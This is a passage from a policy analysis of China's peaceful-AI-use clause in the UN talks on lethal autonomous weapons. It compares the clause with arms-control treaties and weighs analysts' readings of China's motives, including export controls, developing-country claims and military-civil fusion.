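The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most useful comparison because its ban depends on what a chemical is for. Article II counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A waterworks can therefore keep chlorine to treat water, but nobody may keep it for a gas attack. Article XI requires the parties to implement the treaty in a way that avoids hampering their economic or technological development. The civilian chemical industry continues to operate even though the ban covers development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use.

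The Chemical Weapons Convention does place some burden on civilian industry. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in some inks but is also a precursor of mustard gas. Plants that handle more than a tonne of it a year must declare it, and larger ones can be inspected. The burden on ink makers comes from verification, so it supports the worry about inspections but not the case for a narrow ban.

The Biological Weapons Convention also defines what it bans by purpose, and Article X protects peaceful exchange and development in similar terms. It has no inspection system. UNIDIR attributes the failure of talks to create one to the difficulty of regulating dual-use materials and to key states' reluctance to restrain their industries or risk losing proprietary information. Without inspections, laboratories avoided a good deal of paperwork, but the Soviet Union was also able to join the treaty and secretly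 run a huge biological weapons programme.

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty goes further and recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, provided that countries respect the treaty's limits on nuclear weapons. Yet civilian nuclear power is subject to inspections and strict export controls. Governments can cite a peaceful-use clause in a dispute, as Iran has done over uranium enrichment, but the clause does not remove the controls or settle how far they should extend.

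AI differs from all three technologies in ways that matter for enforcement. The amount of a chemical a factory holds can reveal something about its purpose, whereas one copy of a program is enough for any number of drones. The GGE also took a different approach to definition in September 2026. Its chair recorded that the description of LAWS depends on what a system can do, and that the group had not adopted proposals based on its intended purpose or primary function. This stops an army from exempting an armed drone by calling it a reconnaissance aircraft. A rescue drone would still fall outside the description if it had no weapon.

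The older treaties suggest that a broad prohibition can still protect peaceful technology. China itself seems comfortable combining the two in other fields. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*, delivered for China at the General Assembly, Shen (2025) called for completely eliminating the threat of biological and chemical weapons while ensuring the peaceful use of both technologies.

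China chose the protocol on blinding lasers as the precedent for its own proposal. That protocol prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. It has no peaceful-use clause, but eye surgeons have continued to use lasers. The December 2025 rolling text has no such clause either. States could add one modelled on Article XI without prohibiting fewer weapons, but they would still have to decide how much inspection and control of components it allowed.

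## How analysts interpret the position

Analysts have said little directly about why China keeps raising peaceful AI development if the kind of ban it has proposed would barely affect civilian AI. Most write about China's wider position, especially its support for such a narrow ban. Kania is an exception. She quotes China's April 2018 sentence about not impeding AI development, but gives it only a few lines at the end of an article about weapons. Applying the other analysts' work to the peaceful-use clause is mostly a matter of inference.

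### Room to develop weapons

Kania interprets China's position as strategically ambiguous, supporting a ban in terms vague enough to leave its own military free to build what it likes. As part of her evidence, she notes that on 13 April 2018, the day China called for a ban on use, its air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. China's position paper from a few days earlier had also left out the support for a binding protocol that China had expressed in 2016.

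She also compares two Chinese definitions. A 2011 dictionary of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, defines an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The drone with the recall button would easily fit that definition, but it falls outside the ban that China's diplomats propose.

The contest is weaker evidence than it looks, because China had proposed to ban only use, and a competition to develop swarms did not contradict that. The definitions are stronger evidence, because they show that the Chinese military had a broader working idea of an AI weapon than the one China's diplomats presented in Geneva. Kania still thinks China is unlikely to be eager to let such weapons operate freely, since PLA commanders prize central control and hesitate to give even their human subordinates much freedom.

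Kania calls China's emphasis on AI development unsurprising, but adds that the boundary between military and civilian AI is blurred, especially in China. Her main worry seems to be that outsiders can't tell which AI is peaceful, rather than that peaceful AI deserves no protection.

Gerald Mako reached a similar view of the wider position in the March 2026 Lieber Institute article, with eight more years of evidence. Mako finds that China's threshold for a ban did not change through the 2025 sessions, and that such a ban would leave out many systems China is developing. Some of these could break humanitarian law, for example by failing to tell civilians from fighters in a crowded street. China must review the legality of new weapons under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, but it discloses very little about its reviews. Mako notes that other major powers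 are similarly secretive.

Mako expected China to spend 2026 asking to wait for conditions to mature while protecting the PLA's plans for AI. The article gives a reason for China to want a narrow ban but doesn't discuss the peaceful-use clause. That reason doesn't by itself explain the clause, because a government with the same motive could have talked only about defence.

Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023), in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, agree that China sets an "extremely high threshold" but suggest a different motive. They think a ban appeals to China as a way to restrain its adversaries, above all the United States. Many Chinese analysts see the United States as the leader in this technology, having watched the Gulf War and the American drone campaigns after 2001. China's warnings about states that use AI to start wars or pursue hegemony fit this view.

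A difficulty with this account is that a ban applying only to weapons with all five of China's characteristics would hardly restrain the United States either. Bode and colleagues, who sat in on GGE meetings, also saw no great urgency in the Chinese delegation about a binding instrument. The motive is plausible only if Chinese officials expect the United States to build such extreme weapons soon.

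Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) study how Chinese officials, companies and soldiers understand human control in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*. In interviews that seem to come from the same research, Chinese delegates to the GGE denied that China's definition of autonomous weapons was narrow. They said that weapons with no human oversight at all could soon exist, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States.

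Jinghan Zeng, a professor at Lancaster University, gave a similar account to the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee in September 2023. According to the transcript, *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023), Zeng said that Chinese diplomats consider the definition necessary. Zeng personally thought it set the bar too high, because no known weapon met it and there would be nothing to ban.

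The delegates' answer is a fair reply to the charge of bad faith, because an official who expects weapons without human oversight within a few years can sincerely want to outlaw them. It is a much less complete defence of the definition. Fear of an unsupervised weapon explains why China lists autonomy and perhaps the impossibility of termination, but not why the weapon must also kill indiscriminately and go on learning before a ban applies. Even if the delegates are entirely sincere, the PLA could still have all the freedom that Kania and Mako describe.

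Zeng argues that China is not a single actor. Its diplomats want to help write international norms, while parts of the military would prefer fewer norms, and Zeng told the committee that outsiders do not know which view prevails. Even within the PLA, some writers prioritise human control, while others want to remove as much of it as possible to gain an advantage over the United States. Qiao-Franco and Bode likewise trace China's ambivalence to competing practices in the economy, science and technology, defence, and diplomacy.

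If they are right, the clause may have more than one purpose. A science ministry could support it to protect research, and a general could support it for a different reason.

Qiao-Franco and Bode also come close to discussing the clause on peaceful uses when they argue that China defines LAWS narrowly to separate them from the uses of AI it considers "beneficial". A narrow definition would support the clause by leaving more AI for it to protect. But beneficial uses are not always peaceful. In its 2022 working paper, China wrote that military AI should help to reduce combatant casualties and protect civilians. China might consider a system that did so beneficial, but a clause about peaceful uses would not cover it because it would still be military.

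### Access to technology

Another interpretation is that China is really objecting to export controls, which governments use to block or license sales of sensitive goods to other countries. The evidence comes more from China's actions elsewhere at the United Nations than from analysts of the Geneva talks.

In 2021 China took a resolution on the peaceful uses of technology to the General Assembly. The First Committee adopted it on 3 November and the full Assembly on 24 December. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The 76th UNGA First Committee Adopted Resolution Promoting International Cooperation* (2021) lists 27 co-sponsors, including China, Russia, Pakistan and Cuba. The resolution urges all states to take concrete measures to promote international cooperation, "without prejudice to their non-proliferation obligations". It opens by recalling the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological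 Weapons Convention, both of which have peaceful-use clauses.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs dates its position paper on military AI to 13 December 2021, between the two votes. The paper ends with the complaint about "man-made barriers" and stretched ideas of national security. China brought this complaint to the CCW during a campaign on the same subject in New York, and the two seem likely to be connected.

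The campaign was far more divisive than anything in the guiding principles. The UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021) received 78 votes in favour and 53 against, with 32 abstentions, so fewer than half of the UN's 193 members supported it.

The opponents included the United States, the United Kingdom and the members of the European Union. Broadly, they argued that existing export controls do not hinder legitimate trade, and they feared that the resolution would weaken the groups of supplier countries that coordinate those controls, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU all sent written views for a United Nations compilation the following year. The UN General Assembly then adopted a second resolution, *Promoting international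 cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2022), by which time the subject had its own agenda item.

Some states that allowed a peaceful-use clause into the GGE's texts were unwilling to vote for a resolution on peaceful uses. The most likely explanation is that exporting countries lose nothing by agreeing that CCW members should not hamper peaceful AI, but might lose a good deal from a campaign against trade restrictions.

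In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, partly because the chips have military uses. A month later, China complained of "malicious obstruction". The chip rules are an obvious possible cause of the harsher tone, though the timing doesn't prove it.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) offers a related reading of a different Chinese document, a general position paper on AI governance. It reads that document's warning against frameworks that might contain China's progress as "a red line against enforceable ceilings". It also cites a Chinese vice minister who said in November 2023 that all countries, whatever their size, have equal rights to develop and use AI.

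This argument conflates limiting China's progress with discriminating against China. A ceiling on AI that applied to every country would limit China's progress without discriminating against it, while an export control discriminates by design. A demand for equal rights is therefore a good argument against the export control, but not against the ceiling or a ban on autonomous weapons that binds every country equally.

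The access reading fits the sentences from December 2021 and November 2022 very well. It fits those from April 2018 and July 2022 less well, because they concern a prejudged outcome and a general prohibition on weapons, neither of which is an export control. The April 2025 wording could be read either way.

China's own conduct also weakens the complaint. It has required licences for exports of some drones and drone parts since September 2023. Zeng told the Lords that China's political discourse treats AI as a matter of national security, which includes the security of the regime and the economy as well as the military. With such a broad definition, China is not well placed to accuse others of overstretching the notion. This doesn't show that its objection is insincere, since hypocrisy is common in trade disputes and Chinese firms did lose access to chips they wanted.

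A peaceful-use clause in an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) would probably not restore China's access to restricted chips. Export controls are mostly national law, and a government would deny that its controls hampered peaceful use. China would, however, gain agreed language to cite against those controls.

### A claim on behalf of poorer countries

China usually describes the right to technology as belonging to all countries, and its co-sponsors in 2021 were mostly developing states. A sympathetic reader could therefore take the clause as a claim about development, namely that rules about weapons poorer countries will never build should not deny them the chance to get technology that rich countries already have.

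China's own papers for the CCW give this only modest support. In the 2021 paper, China asks developed countries to help developing ones with "governance capacity" rather than technology. The 2022 working paper mentions developing countries once, where China wants the GGE to explain basic concepts to them more clearly. The help for poorer countries described in the November 2025 paper is unrelated to AI access and consists of support for clearing landmines, which China had given to more than 40 countries since 1998 (Chinese government, 2025).

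Developing countries have also stated their own position. In a report for Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Zhu Rongsheng, Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Su Shi (2023) describe two coalitions in the talks. They drew on 21 interviews with delegates and notes from six GGE meetings they observed. One coalition, led by the United States, favours voluntary good practices. The other, a group of 13 developing countries including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, wants a binding treaty against both developing and using these weapons.

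Analysts attribute the split partly to the gap in technology. States that cannot keep up in military AI have more reason to limit it by treaty, and less to lose by doing so. Some of these states also fear that powerful countries will test autonomous weapons on other people's territory, as the United States, Britain and France did with nuclear weapons in the South Pacific. Argentina pointed out that countries that make these weapons can assess them far better than countries that import them.

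These governments share China's concern about unequal technology but want much stricter rules than China does. Of the 13, only Kazakhstan and Venezuela are listed as co-sponsors of China's 2021 resolution, though others may have voted for it, since voting takes less commitment than co-sponsoring. This makes it hard to regard China as the developing world's spokesman on this subject.

Poorer countries also care about peaceful uses. Cuba and Pakistan co-sponsored the resolution, and in the GGE both objected to discussing the benefits of autonomous weapons, arguing that the CCW exists to restrict weapons. They see access to civilian technology as compatible with tough rules on weapons.

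Zhu and colleagues place China in neither coalition and do not discuss the peaceful-use clause. They cite China's 2021 paper, alongside NATO and Pentagon documents, as a sign that major powers are turning to soft ethical rules. In that respect, China looks more like the United States than like the group of 13. Zhu and colleagues are also cautious about China's favourite precedent, the protocol on blinding lasers, which they call a limited ban whose success does not show that a complete ban on LAWS would follow.

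A more modest reading is that the clause is routine diplomatic language. Many states accept it, it obliges them to do very little, and a delegation may repeat it mainly because it is already in the guiding principles. This probably explains why nobody has fought hard over the GGE's sentence. It would also explain why China could leave the point out of its November 2025 paper without anyone noticing a change of policy. But governments don't usually spend two years on a contested General Assembly resolution over routine language, so this reading fits the agreed sentence but doesn't explain China's complaints about access well.

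### Military-civil fusion

Any clause that protects peaceful AI assumes that people can distinguish it from military AI. China's national policy of military-civil fusion makes this harder. Zeng describes the policy as encouraging universities, research institutes, state-owned enterprises and private companies to work with the PLA so that civilian talent and money strengthen the military.

Suppose a computer vision company in Shenzhen sells traffic software to a city and, under this policy, also works on target recognition for the army. It wants to buy advanced chips from abroad. China can truthfully say that the company needs them for peaceful work, but they may also end up training a weapon, and the exporting government has no practical way to find out. Refusing the sale would hamper a peaceful use, while allowing it might help arm the PLA, and the clause does not settle which risk matters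 more.

Military-civil fusion undermines China's case for access to technology much more than its case against broad weapons rules. A ban on using certain weapons would not affect a company's traffic software, even if the company worked closely with the army. Fusion becomes a problem when a rule depends on who the customer is or what a component is for.

The fusion of China's military and civilian sectors appeared limited, at least as of 2023. Zeng said that the PLA had traditionally distrusted private firms, that firms faced legal risks in taking military contracts, and that the policy would take years to show its effects. The United States also mixes the two sectors. Bode and colleagues describe how the Pentagon sought to use Silicon Valley's technology, and how collaboration continued after employee protests led Google to withdraw from Project Maven, a military AI programme, in 2018.

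It is harder, however, for a Chinese company to refuse military work. Zeng told the Lords that open resistance to the government's agenda is not really visible in China. A foreign supplier has less reason to trust a Chinese firm's promise to stay out of military work if the firm could not keep that promise under pressure. This is probably the best argument for treating the Chinese policy as a special problem, and it depends more on the relationship between the state and business than on the technology.

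Chinese military scholars have written frankly about the talks. Liu Yangyue (2018), of the National University of Defense Technology, thought a firm arms control regime was unlikely because the incentives to develop and use autonomous weapons were so strong. Liu preferred non-binding "soft laws" and thought China could play a more positive role in creating them "while protecting its strategic interests".

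Long Kun and Xu Nengwu, of the same university, went further in 2020, urging China to gain influence in the talks and also to speed up military-civil fusion in case the talks failed. This is a sensible enough hedge for a country that cannot count on a treaty, and strategists in Washington could easily give the same advice.

Their advice is awkward for the peaceful-use clause, though. Through the clause, China asks other countries to treat civilian research as separate from military work, but Long and Xu would have China draw on that research for military purposes if diplomacy fails. They were giving advice, not stating government policy, but their university belongs to the Chinese military. A foreign official who wanted grounds for refusing an export licence could cite them.
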